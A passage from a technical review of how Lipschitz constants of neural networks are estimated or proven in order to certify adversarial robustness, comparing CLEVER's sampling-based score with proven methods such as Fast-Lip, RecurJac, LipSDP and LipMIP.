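where ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, the rounding barely alters an image, so the combined classifier f(x) = g(h(x)) is about as fragile as g. But the graph of h is a staircase, flat everywhere except at its jumps. A random point almost never lands exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient of f is zero and CLEVER treats f as constant. The score is then simply the cap, 5.

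This example is flawed because CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The new staircase is Lipschitz, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling a point on one as small as desired.

Goodfellow doesn't work out the odds for CLEVER's published settings, but they are easy to calculate in exact arithmetic. Suppose that the ramps fill 10⁻¹⁰ of each step and that the image has 784 pixels. A sample has a non-zero gradient only if at least one pixel value lies on a ramp, which has a probability of about 784 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 7.84 × 10⁻⁸. The chance that all 512,000 samples miss is

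(1 − 7.84 × 10⁻⁸)^512,000 ≈ e^(−0.040) ≈ 0.96

For the seven-layer MNIST network in the CLEVER paper, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 1.5 to reach the runner-up class. A score of 5 would be more than three times that. The exact local constant would give a safe but uselessly small radius here, because the ramps are 10¹⁰ times as steep as the line they replace.

The ramps must get narrower as the number of inputs grows, or sampling will find them. In Goodfellow's drawing, each ramp is a fifth as wide as a step. With 784 pixels, a single sample would avoid every ramp of that width with probability 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁷⁶. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 inputs, repeated sampling would almost certainly find ramps that fill 10⁻¹⁰ of each step, but it would miss ramps a thousand times narrower 99% of the time.

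A careful user would notice that all 500 batch maxima equal zero. A small change to the example, which is not in Goodfellow's note, removes this warning sign. If the flat parts of the staircase instead rise at a tenth of the normal rate and the ramps supply the rest, then each gradient of f away from the ramps is a tenth of g's gradient at almost the same point. Apart from scale, the batch maxima have nearly the same distribution as g's. They should therefore pass the goodness-of-fit test about as often, even though the score is ten times too high, up to the cap.

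### The same problem without a staircase

A staircase can arise without anyone adding it on purpose, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A program's output therefore changes in small jumps, even where the formula behind it is smooth. Goodfellow concludes that every function on a digital computer is either constant or not Lipschitz, so the conditions of CLEVER's theory never hold in practice.

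His more practical example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function that levels off at 0 and 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1. Software usually computes the slope as s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's value, which gives exactly zero here. A network with many such saturated units can appear flat in CLEVER's gradient samples even though its output still changes over larger distances.

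As Goodfellow points out, a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate is wrong.

### What the CLEVER authors replied

In the code repository kept by huanzhang12, the CLEVER authors call Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper". They intend CLEVER for network designers, who know every operation in the network, and they reject his argument about digital computers. Their software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. It doesn't subtract two nearly equal outputs, so rounding does not make the gradient zero. For a program that computes 3x, automatic differentiation returns 3, even though rounding makes the output a step function.

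This is a good answer to the broadest form of the finite-precision argument, but it doesn't deal with saturation. In their follow-up paper, Weng and colleagues note that CLEVER uses the scores before the softmax, so saturation at the network's output is harmless. Hidden units can still saturate, and automatic differentiation then multiplies by a slope that has rounded to zero. The follow-up tests a network with tanh units, which level off as sigmoids do.

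Earlier proofs that automatic differentiation is "almost always correct" concern real numbers, but programs use a finite set of machine numbers, as Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) note in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. A finite set has measure zero among the reals, so those proofs alone can't rule out errors at the parameter values a computer can store.

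For a deliberate staircase, the authors needed something else, because automatic differentiation correctly returns zero on each flat part. In August 2018 they added Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to their code, a technique that Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had used to break masked defences. The program applies the rounding h when it computes the scores, but pretends that h is the identity when it computes the gradient:

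∇f(h(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at h(x)

Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet and 100 ImageNet photographs, skipping misclassified ones. One transformation cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3, which leaves eight levels. The other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. The average Euclidean scores were:

| Input transformation | Runner-up | Random rival | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
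| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

The Carlini–Wagner distances for the same images were 0.206, 0.528 and 0.661. Either transformation lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so hiding the gradients did not raise the network's score. The paper concludes that its results "remedy the concerns" that Goodfellow raised.

BPDA does remedy the concern about a known staircase. But Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew what was masking the gradients and removed it. He objected that users often won't know. Masking that arises during training is spread across the network's own weights, so BPDA has no separate layer to replace.

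BPDA also makes the score describe a network without the rounding, because the substituted gradients belong to that network. A radius that is safe for it may be unsafe for the rounded network. In an example with one input, h rounds x down to a multiple of 1/8 and the margin is h(x) − 0.1. At x = 0.13, h is 0.125 and the margin is 0.025. BPDA takes the slope to be 1, so the score is 0.025. But lowering x by slightly more than 0.005 reduces h to 0 and the margin to −0.1. The score is five times too high, and more samples would not lower it, because every substituted gradient equals 1.

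The follow-up's second-order score does not resolve the objection either, because a staircase function has zero slope and zero curvature on its flat parts.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agrees with Goodfellow and concludes that CLEVER has "a soundness problem". That seems right. The reply defends the score as a tool for a designer who looks for gradient masking and corrects it. The score may be useful for that, but that doesn't make it a lower bound, even for an undefended network.

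### A sampled maximum errs in the unsafe direction

The largest correctly computed gradient norm in a sample is at most the true maximum over the ball. Using it as the Lipschitz constant therefore makes the radius too large, unless the sample happens to reach that maximum, in which case the radius is exactly right.

More samples reduce the error, but slowly if the steep places are rare. Suppose the steepest points fill 10⁻⁷ of the ball. The chance that 512,000 independent samples miss them all is (1 − 10⁻⁷)^512,000, or about 95%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30 million samples, nearly 60 times as many. In practice, nobody knows in advance how rare the steepest points are.

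In high dimensions, a region that holds only 10⁻⁷ of a ball's volume can contain most of the perturbations that matter. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 4.9 fills only 0.98⁷⁸⁴, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, of a ball of radius 5. If the 512,000 points are uniform over the larger ball, as Weng and colleagues describe, there is a 93% chance that none of them lies within 4.9 of the image. The average Euclidean scores for the MNIST networks were all below 3.4, so whether those scores are safe depends on the gradients close to the image, which the method almost never measures.

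Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the network. If the network is steeper near the image than in the outer shell, the estimate will tend to be too low. There is weak evidence that it is steeper near the image. A point at distance 5 is a very noisy picture, and Zou and colleagues found smaller slopes for noise than for photographs in their copy of AlexNet, but that was a different network and a different kind of noise.

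### What the extreme value theorem requires

CLEVER fits a distribution to the maxima of batches of sampled gradient norms and uses its upper endpoint to estimate the true maximum. This endpoint can be higher than every sample, which corrects the samples' usual underestimate if the fitted distribution holds all the way up to the true maximum, but the samples can't establish that it does.

The earlier illustration of the fit had a margin of 2 and a true constant of 3, and the randomly sampled gradient norms became steadily rarer towards 3. If the norm were 30 in a part of the ball that fills 10⁻⁷ of its volume, then in 95% of runs no sample would land there, and the batch maxima, the fitted curve and the goodness-of-fit test would not change. The estimate would still be about 3 and the score 0.667, but the correct constant, 30, would certify a distance of only 0.067. There may be no adversarial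 example between 0.067 and 0.667, because the steep part may lie where it doesn't change the classification, but sampling doesn't rule one out.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem doesn't exclude such cases, because it describes only the limit as batch size grows. As Weng and colleagues state it, the theorem also requires the limiting distribution to be non-degenerate, meaning not concentrated on a single value.

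Strictly speaking, a ReLU network never meets this condition. The gradient of a margin is constant within each linear region, and a ball contains parts of only finitely many regions, so the sampled norm can take only finitely many values. If the highest value fills a share p of the ball, a batch of n points includes it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This tends to 1 as n grows. In the limit, every batch has the same maximum, and no rescaling can turn a single value into a Weibull distribution. Luo and colleagues say that CLEVER replaces the search for the largest gradient norm with an estimate of the distribution's right endpoint, but the theorem doesn't justify that step for ReLU networks.

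In practice, a large network has so many regions that batches of 1,024 points are far from this limit, and their maxima can look like draws from a smooth distribution. The Weibull curve may then fit very well, but it is an empirical description of the observed maxima, and extending it to the endpoint is an extrapolation. For a network with smooth activation functions, the theorem's conditions may hold, but the theorem still doesn't give the batch size needed.

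Passing a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not prove robustness either, because the test checks the fitted curve only over the sampled range. CLEVER also uses the same 500 maxima to fit the curve and to test it, which makes a rejection less likely than the nominal 5% level suggests.

The fit can also overestimate the constant. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method that computes proven bounds. CLEVER's constants were almost always slightly too low, with an average error of about −1%. But for one ReLU network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER put the constant at around 127 after 251 rounds of training, and below 4 at all other stages. The proven method showed that the spike was an error, which nobody could have known from CLEVER's estimates alone. An average error of 1% is impressive for an estimate, but even a constant that is 1%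 too low gives a radius that has not been proved.

### Estimates with a stated confidence

Some later methods attach a probability to a sampled Lipschitz constant. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, needed one for planning the movements of a quadrotor and a robot arm. They wanted to bound the difference between the machine's real motion and a learned model of it. Their method fits and tests a reverse Weibull distribution as CLEVER does, but it uses slopes between pairs of random points and adds a safety margin to the endpoint:

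estimate = fitted endpoint + Φ⁻¹(ρ) × standard error

Here ρ is the desired probability that the estimate is high enough, and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard errors. For ρ = 0.975, the method adds 1.96 standard errors. Each complete plan relies on three such constants, so the stated probability for the plan is ρ³, or about 93%.

Knuth and colleagues state that the samples must be independent and identically distributed, the real system must be deterministic, the fit must pass the test, and the probability holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The added margin allows for random error in fitting a Weibull curve, but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong. In the example with a hidden slope of 30, the standard error would be the same without the hidden slope.

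*Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) uses the same method to help prove that a network of unknown physical subsystems is stable. It assumes that the subsystems are Lipschitz and that the measurement noise is bounded and varies smoothly. If the fit fails the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the algorithm collects more samples or changes the sampling distance and tries again. Repeating the test until it passes makes a pass even weaker evidence. The stability theorem is proved for known constants, but one of these constants comes from the fitted curve.

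Estimates can also do well on functions whose Lipschitz constants are known. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) reports small errors in each of 100 runs on benchmark functions, and more cautious estimates when the user asks for more confidence. These results are good evidence about those functions, but a new network may have steep regions that the benchmarks lack.

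Keslin (2026) states that data can't give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless every input has been sampled, because the constant is a maximum over all inputs. Despite its title, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* constructs a lower confidence bound. It tests, for each candidate constant, whether any function no steeper than that could plausibly have produced the data, and the bound is the smallest candidate that passes.

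Keslin proves that this bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. The proof assumes normally distributed noise with bounded variance, a compact set of inputs, independently chosen inputs and more than three measurements at each one. Keslin adds that a user can make the bound exceed the true constant more often by lowering the required confidence. But the sample size needed to make this probable depends on the unknown function.

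Sampling can support a rigorous statement about a share of the ball, for any network and any finite number of samples. Let M be the largest of 512,000 independently sampled gradient norms. If the gradient norm exceeded M on more than a share ε of the ball, the probability that every sample missed that region would be at most (1 − ε)^512,000. Setting this to 5% gives ε ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, so with 95% confidence, the gradient norm exceeds M on at most about six millionths of the ball. The calculation doesn't limit how large the norm can be there, and a Lipschitz certificate needs a limit everywhere.

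Control engineers call this kind of reasoning the scenario approach. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies it to neural networks that certify the safety of a controller. It guarantees with high confidence that the set of states violating the conditions is very small, but the set may not be empty. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), such guarantees remain probabilistic even when the system is deterministic. Assuming a Lipschitz condition can rule out the remaining violations, because the condition limits how much a function can change between sampled points.

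That would be circular if the unknown were the same Lipschitz constant. Bounding the largest gradient from samples instead requires a proven limit on how fast the gradient changes. ReLU networks have no such limit, because their gradients jump. Smooth networks can have one, but the sampled points must also lie close together. Covering a ball of radius 5 in 784 dimensions takes at least 5⁷⁸⁴ balls of radius 1, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

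### Why sampling works for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random samples too, yet it produces valid certificates with a stated confidence. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee for this method. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above 1/2, the smoothed decision cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

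σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The user only has to estimate p. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, a standard confidence bound for proportions shows, with 99.9% confidence, that p is at least about 0.989. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, or about 0.57. The estimate needs no limit theorem or fitted endpoint, because exact confidence bounds for a proportion exist at every sample size.

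If the classifier behaves strangely on noisy copies with a total probability of 10⁻⁷, they can change p by at most 10⁻⁷, whereas a region of that size can change the maximum gradient norm by any factor. A staircase causes no trouble either, because the method uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients.

Randomized smoothing is also a Lipschitz argument. Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ as the input moves, whatever the original network. The noise level therefore fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance, and the samples are used to estimate the margin. CLEVER instead computes the margin exactly and uses sampled gradients to estimate the constant.

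The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. In this example, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong and takes 100,000 runs of the network, while a certificate from a known Lipschitz constant takes one run.

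## Tighter bounds that are still proofs

Random sampling can miss the steepest point in a ball, so a proof has to cover every point. Hein and Andriushchenko did this for networks with one hidden layer by bounding the slope of every hidden unit. Later methods do it for deeper networks and differ mainly in how much looser their bounds get with each layer.

### Fast-Lip, step by step

Some of CLEVER's developers published a proven counterpart three months after the score itself. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* calls it Fast-Lip. The gradient of a ReLU network depends on the input only through which ReLUs are on. In a small ball, many ReLUs never switch, and only the others make the gradient uncertain. For a ball of radius R around x, the calculation goes as follows:

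1. Bound the input of every ReLU over the ball. For a first-layer unit with weights w, the input can move by exactly R·‖w‖_q in either direction, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. For deeper units, the method encloses each earlier ReLU that might switch between two parallel lines. If its input y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then u/(u − l)·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l)·(y − l). With lines in place of the ReLUs, the deeper unit's input lies between two linear functions of x, and the extremes of a linear function over a ball have a simple formula.
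2. Sort the ReLUs. A ReLU is always on if its input can't fall below zero, always off if its input can't rise above zero, and undecided otherwise.
3. Bound each slope across the first two weight matrices. The slope of a second-layer unit with respect to one pixel is a sum of weight products, one for each first-layer ReLU that is on. ReLUs that are always on contribute a fixed amount, and ReLUs that are always off contribute nothing. For the lower limit, count only the negative products of the undecided ReLUs, and for the upper limit only the positive ones. If the fixed part is 2 and the undecided products are 0.5, 0.3 and −1, the slope lies between 1 and 2.8.
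4. Repeat this for each further layer, multiplying the next weights by intervals instead of by single numbers.
5. Take the largest absolute value that each entry of the margin's gradient could have. The dual norm of the vector of these maxima is an upper bound on the local cross-Lipschitz constant.

The certified radius is then the margin divided by this bound, or R if that is smaller.

For the chain of ten identity networks, the product bound is 1,024. Around x = 1, with R below 1, Fast-Lip returns the exact slope of 1 because no ReLU can switch. Once the ball extends past zero, every ReLU is undecided and Fast-Lip's bound rises to 1,024.

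Real networks fall in between. The table gives average certified radii in the Euclidean norm over 100 images with random rival classes, next to the distances at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. The layer counts include the output layer, and the times are for one image on one processor core.

| Network | Product bound | Fast-Lip | Attack | Fast-Lip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.402 | 0.590 | 1.878 | 0.23 s |
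| MNIST, 3 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.102 | 0.270 | 2.039 | 0.91 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.177 | 0.065 | 1.892 | 2.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 2,048 wide | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.950 | 49 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, 2,048 wide | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.764 | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 1,024 wide | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.973 | 27 s |

In the Euclidean norm, Fast-Lip certifies a smaller radius than the product bound on two of the six networks, which is surprising for a local method. The reason is probably that steps 4 and 5 let each entry of the gradient take its worst value at a different point of the ball, and the Euclidean norm then adds up these worst values. The product bound handles ReLUs crudely but treats each weight matrix exactly. In the maximum norm, Fast-Lip certified a larger radius on every network. On the three-layer MNIST network, for example, it certified 0.0124, compared with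 0.00007 for the product bound.

Even where Fast-Lip does better, its radius shrinks quickly with depth. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius is 0.0041, which is about the size of changing one colour value of one pixel by one grey level. CLEVER's average score for the same network was 0.51. If that estimate is close to the radius from the exact local constant, Fast-Lip overestimates the constant by a factor of about a hundred.

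An exact verifier called Reluplex could compute the minimum distortion in the maximum norm for networks only 20 neurons wide. Fast-Lip certified on average 35% of that minimum for two-layer networks and 21% for three-layer networks.

### What RecurJac improves

Fast-Lip stores an interval for each slope but does not record where the interval came from. Suppose two routes through a network each have slope 1 + s, where s is the unknown slope of an undecided ReLU that both routes share, and the output is the difference between the routes. The output's true slope is always 0, but Fast-Lip stores only that each route's slope is between 1 and 2, so it bounds the output's slope between −1 and 1.

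*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) keeps more of the formula by working backwards from the output. If it can establish the sign of the slope from a ReLU to the output, it uses that sign to find the ReLU's worst-case setting. It then fixes the ReLU at that setting and merges the weight matrices on either side into one. This leaves the same problem for a network with one layer fewer, and the method repeats. In the example, the two routes cancel and the answer is 0. Where the sign remains unknown, RecurJac uses intervals instead.

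The method also handles other activation functions whose slopes are non-negative and bounded, such as tanh and the sigmoid. Its running time is at most that of Fast-Lip multiplied by the number of layers. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units, computing one local constant took 10.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 for Fast-Lip. A variant that works forwards from the input sometimes gave a slightly tighter bound but took between one and five hours.

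For small balls, RecurJac's constants were up to a hundred times smaller than Fast-Lip's. The gain in certified radius was more modest. These are averages in the maximum norm for runner-up classes on MNIST networks 1,024 units wide:

| Network | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary training | 0.0180 | 0.0226 |
| 3 layers, adversarial training | 0.0964 | 0.1157 |
| 4 layers, ordinary training | 0.0160 | 0.0210 |
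| 4 layers, adversarial training | 0.0423 | 0.0735 |

In this table, adversarial training increases the radius more than switching to the better algorithm does. Training affects both how well a network resists attacks and how much robustness we can prove for it.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) extends this approach by treating the gradient calculation as a network. It encloses each nonlinear step of that calculation between linear functions, as Fast-Lip does for the original network's ReLUs. RecurJac is a special case of this method with looser enclosures. The 2022 method can also split an undecided ReLU into two cases, bound each separately and keep the larger result, which tightens the bound but takes more computation.

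### LipSDP

Fast-Lip and RecurJac bound the gradient entry by entry, which suits the maximum norm better than the Euclidean norm. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds the global Euclidean constant by analyzing all the neurons together.

Compare any two inputs, and let Δx be the difference between them and Δf the difference between the network's outputs. For ReLU number i, let aᵢ be the difference in its input and bᵢ the difference in its output. A ReLU's slope between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, so bᵢ lies somewhere between 0 and aᵢ. This is equivalent to

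bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0

Now suppose that for some number ρ and some non-negative multipliers λᵢ, the inequality

‖Δf‖² + 2·Σᵢ λᵢ·bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖²

holds for every possible Δx and every set of values bᵢ, including values that no real pair of inputs produces. For a real pair, the sum is never negative. Dropping it leaves ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ·‖Δx‖², so the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ.

The inequality's terms are all quadratic, so it holds for all values exactly when a certain matrix built from the weights, ρ and the multipliers has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the smallest ρ that meets this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which standard software reliably finds the best solution.

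The earlier classifier with two inputs is small enough to do by hand. The margin changes by b₁ + 3b₂, and the two ReLUs have a₁ = 3d₁ and a₂ = d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the inputs. With λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 18 and ρ = 18, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is

18(d₁ − b₁/3)² + 18(d₂ − b₂)² + (b₁ − 3b₂)²

which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. LipSDP's bound is √18 = 3√2, the exact global constant, while the product bound was 3√10. The multipliers let the method weigh each ReLU separately, which accounts for the mismatch between the directions that the two layers stretch most.

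These bounds don't rule out activation patterns that no input produces. For the chain of ten identity networks, LipSDP returns 1,024, the same as the product bound, because its slope condition allows every ReLU to have slope 1 at once.

The spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices is a lower limit on what LipSDP can return, but for ReLU networks it is not a valid lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. The two weight matrices of the identity network multiply to 2, for example, but its Lipschitz constant is 1. Fazlyab and colleagues treat the norm as a lower bound on the true constant, and they conclude that LipSDP is nearly exact because it comes close to the norm on MNIST networks with five hidden layers. The comparison shows only that LipSDP's bound is nearly the tightest that the slope condition allows. LipSDP was still tighter than SeqLip on these networks, and it gives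 a proof, which SeqLip's greedy search does not.

The drawback is cost. The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues offer a version with one multiplier per neuron and a faster, looser one with one multiplier per layer. (A third version, which also coupled pairs of neurons, later turned out to be invalid.) On a nine-core computer, a network with a single hidden layer took:

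| Hidden neurons | One multiplier per neuron | One multiplier per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

Tripling the width from 1,000 to 3,000 multiplies the time by about 26, so the time grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons. At that rate, the version with one multiplier per neuron would need more than two centuries for AlexNet, which has about 650,000 neurons, and the computer would run out of memory long before then.

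Splitting a deep network into pieces and multiplying their bounds avoids this. Fazlyab and colleagues computed a bound for a network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons in total in about 12 minutes by cutting it into five-layer pieces. But multiplying across each cut brings back the looseness of the product bound.

### Faster semidefinite bounds

Most entries of LipSDP's matrix are zero because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use this pattern to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The bound stays the same, and the time saved grows with depth. Other researchers have rewritten the semidefinite program so that simple iterative methods can solve it.

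A bound can also be computed without a solver. Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition give a valid bound, even if they aren't the best, so a formula that produces reasonably good multipliers is enough. The crudest choice, a suitable common value for all the neurons in a layer, just reproduces the product bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* looks for better formulas. In 2025, that paper still described LipSDP-based methods as much less scalable in general than the product bound. The July 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still presents the 2019 program as its main example of a convex relaxation.

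A semidefinite program can also bound the Lipschitz constant near a chosen input. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) add conditions that describe a ReLU more precisely than its range of slopes does, and they derive a test that can confirm when the bound is exact. Because the program becomes intractable at hundreds of ReLUs, they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input. A reduction like this is possible because a ReLU that can't switch in that neighbourhood is linear there and needs no conditions of its own.

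### Exact constants, and estimates measured against them

Until 2020, nobody could say how far most of these bounds and estimates were from the true Lipschitz constant, except on tiny examples. Jordan and Dimakis then published LipMIP, which computes the exact local constant when changes in the input are measured by the maximum norm or by the sum of their absolute values.

LipMIP is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. The input x can take any value in the permitted region, while each ReLU gets an unknown that must be 0 or 1. Linear constraints force this unknown to be 1 when the ReLU's input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Further constraints describe backpropagation, in which a ReLU leaves a slope unchanged if its unknown is 1 and makes it zero if its unknown is 0. The solver then looks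 for the x with the largest gradient norm. Because the activation pattern must come from an actual input, the program excludes impossible patterns, which LipSDP cannot do. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) adds that the approach avoids the errors that kinks can cause in estimates from computed gradients.

In rare cases, the program's answer is too large, though it is still a valid upper bound. In the identity network, for example, both ReLUs switch at x = 0, where the constraints leave both unknowns free, so the program can return a slope of 2.

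In the worst case, the number of patterns the solver has to check grows exponentially with the size of the network. A user can stop the solver early and still get a valid upper bound. Allowing the 0-or-1 unknowns to take fractional values turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. It is fast and also gives an upper bound.

They compared the methods on two kinds of small network. The first had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and was trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and the region was a ball of size 0.1 in the maximum norm. The second had ten inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons, and the region was the cube of inputs from 0 to 1. A negative error means the method underestimated the constant.

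| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, artificial data | Time, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | Lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | 21 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
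| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |

On the digit networks, CLEVER's constant was 37% too small on average. An error of that size makes the radius about 59% larger than the exact constant justifies. The largest sampled gradient alone was 42% too small, so fitting a distribution recovered very little of what sampling had missed. On the artificial data CLEVER's constant was too large, so a fixed safety factor can't correct it. Fast-Lip gave a proven bound on the digit networks about ten thousand times faster than CLEVER ran.

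The ranking of the proven bounds depends on the size of the region. In a small ball, most ReLUs may never switch, which makes Fast-Lip's bound tighter. Many more can switch over the whole cube, where LipSDP does far better because it handles those ReLUs together. LipSDP's errors also include the error from converting a global Euclidean constant into a local one for the maximum norm, so the table probably understates how well it bounds the global Euclidean constant.

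Exact values also let researchers study how training changes the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis found that the constant rose during training, and that the other methods' errors grew with it. To their surprise, penalising large weights left a small network with a higher constant than using no penalty. Adversarial training lowered it most. This was one experiment on artificial data, but with a loose bound they could easily have concluded the opposite about the weight penalty.

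Jordan and Dimakis proved their hardness result for the two norms that LipMIP handles by relating the problem to finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined by an edge, which is notoriously hard to approximate. Under the standard assumption mentioned earlier, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any c above zero, where d is the size of the network's description. When c is small, this factor grows almost in proportion to d.

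*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves a similar result for the minimum distortion itself, measured by the sum of absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of 0.99·ln(n) of it, where n is the number of neurons. Both results concern worst-case networks, so some methods may still work well on the networks people train.

The more recent *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) replaces the integer program with quadratic programs. Their solutions give lower and upper bounds on the constant, and the paper gives conditions under which these bounds are exact. LipMIP took over a minute on average for networks with 60 hidden neurons, with a spread as large as the average, and its creators don't expect it to scale to large image classifiers.

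### Local bounds for AlexNet and VGG-16

The experiments described so far all used networks smaller than AlexNet, the network in the 2013 table. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) covers AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper classifier with 16 weight layers.

They get to this scale by keeping the layer-by-layer product and making each factor local. Their method tracks which values in each layer are zero, and it bounds each weight layer together with the ReLUs that follow it. Bounding them together helps even with ReLUs that can switch on or off within the ball. Suppose a ReLU's input is −2 for the original image and can rise by at most 3 within the ball. Its output then rises by at most 1, but the product bound allows for a rise of 3. They also derive a bound for max-pooling, where the 2013 argument had failed for overlapping windows.

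The local bounds were tighter than the global ones, and Avant and Morgansen used them to certify radii for individual images. With the margin of 10 assumed earlier, the 2013 product bound for AlexNet would have to fall from 792,792 to about 1,800 to certify a radius that covers a change of one level in one colour value of one pixel. It would have to fall to 2.8 to cover the distance at which attacks succeeded.

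A product of local factors is unlikely to get near the second figure, because it still assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum. Local bounds also help less in deeper layers, because the region they must cover grows from layer to layer. If the first layer has a bound of 3 and the second a bound of 10, a ball of radius 0.01 around the image becomes one of radius 0.3 after two layers, where more ReLUs can switch. A smaller ball keeps the factors low, but the certified radius can't exceed the radius of the ball.

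### Why direct bounds on the margin usually certify more

A verifier can show that the margin stays positive by bounding its slope or by bounding the margin itself. The paper that introduced Fast-Lip also presents Fast-Lin, which bounds the margin itself. Fast-Lin carries the parallel lines from step 1 of Fast-Lip through to the output, which gives a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. If the lowest value of that function over the ball is positive, no input in the ball changes the decision. A binary search then finds the largest ball that passes this test.

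An example with one input shows the difference. Let the margin be g(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 1), with the starting point at x = 0. The margin stays at 1 until x = 1, then falls with slope 2 and reaches zero at x = 1.5, so the minimum distortion is 1.5. On a ball of radius R = 1, the local Lipschitz constant is 0 and the certified radius is 1, the radius of the ball. On any larger ball, the constant is 2 and the ratio of margin to constant is 0.5. The best Lipschitz certificate is therefore 1, even with the exact local constant. Fast-Lin certifies every radius up to 1.5, because its upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the ReLU's input range.

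The Lipschitz formula applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path, although here the function is flat along two thirds of it. The same thing happens inside a network. If a ReLU's input ranges from −3 to 0.1, its output cannot exceed 0.1, and a direct bound can use that limit. A bound on the gradient has to allow for the ReLU having a slope of 1.

Zhang and colleagues recover part of this loss without giving up Lipschitz constants. Let L(t) be the local constant for a ball of radius t. They prove that the margin can fall by at most

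∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt

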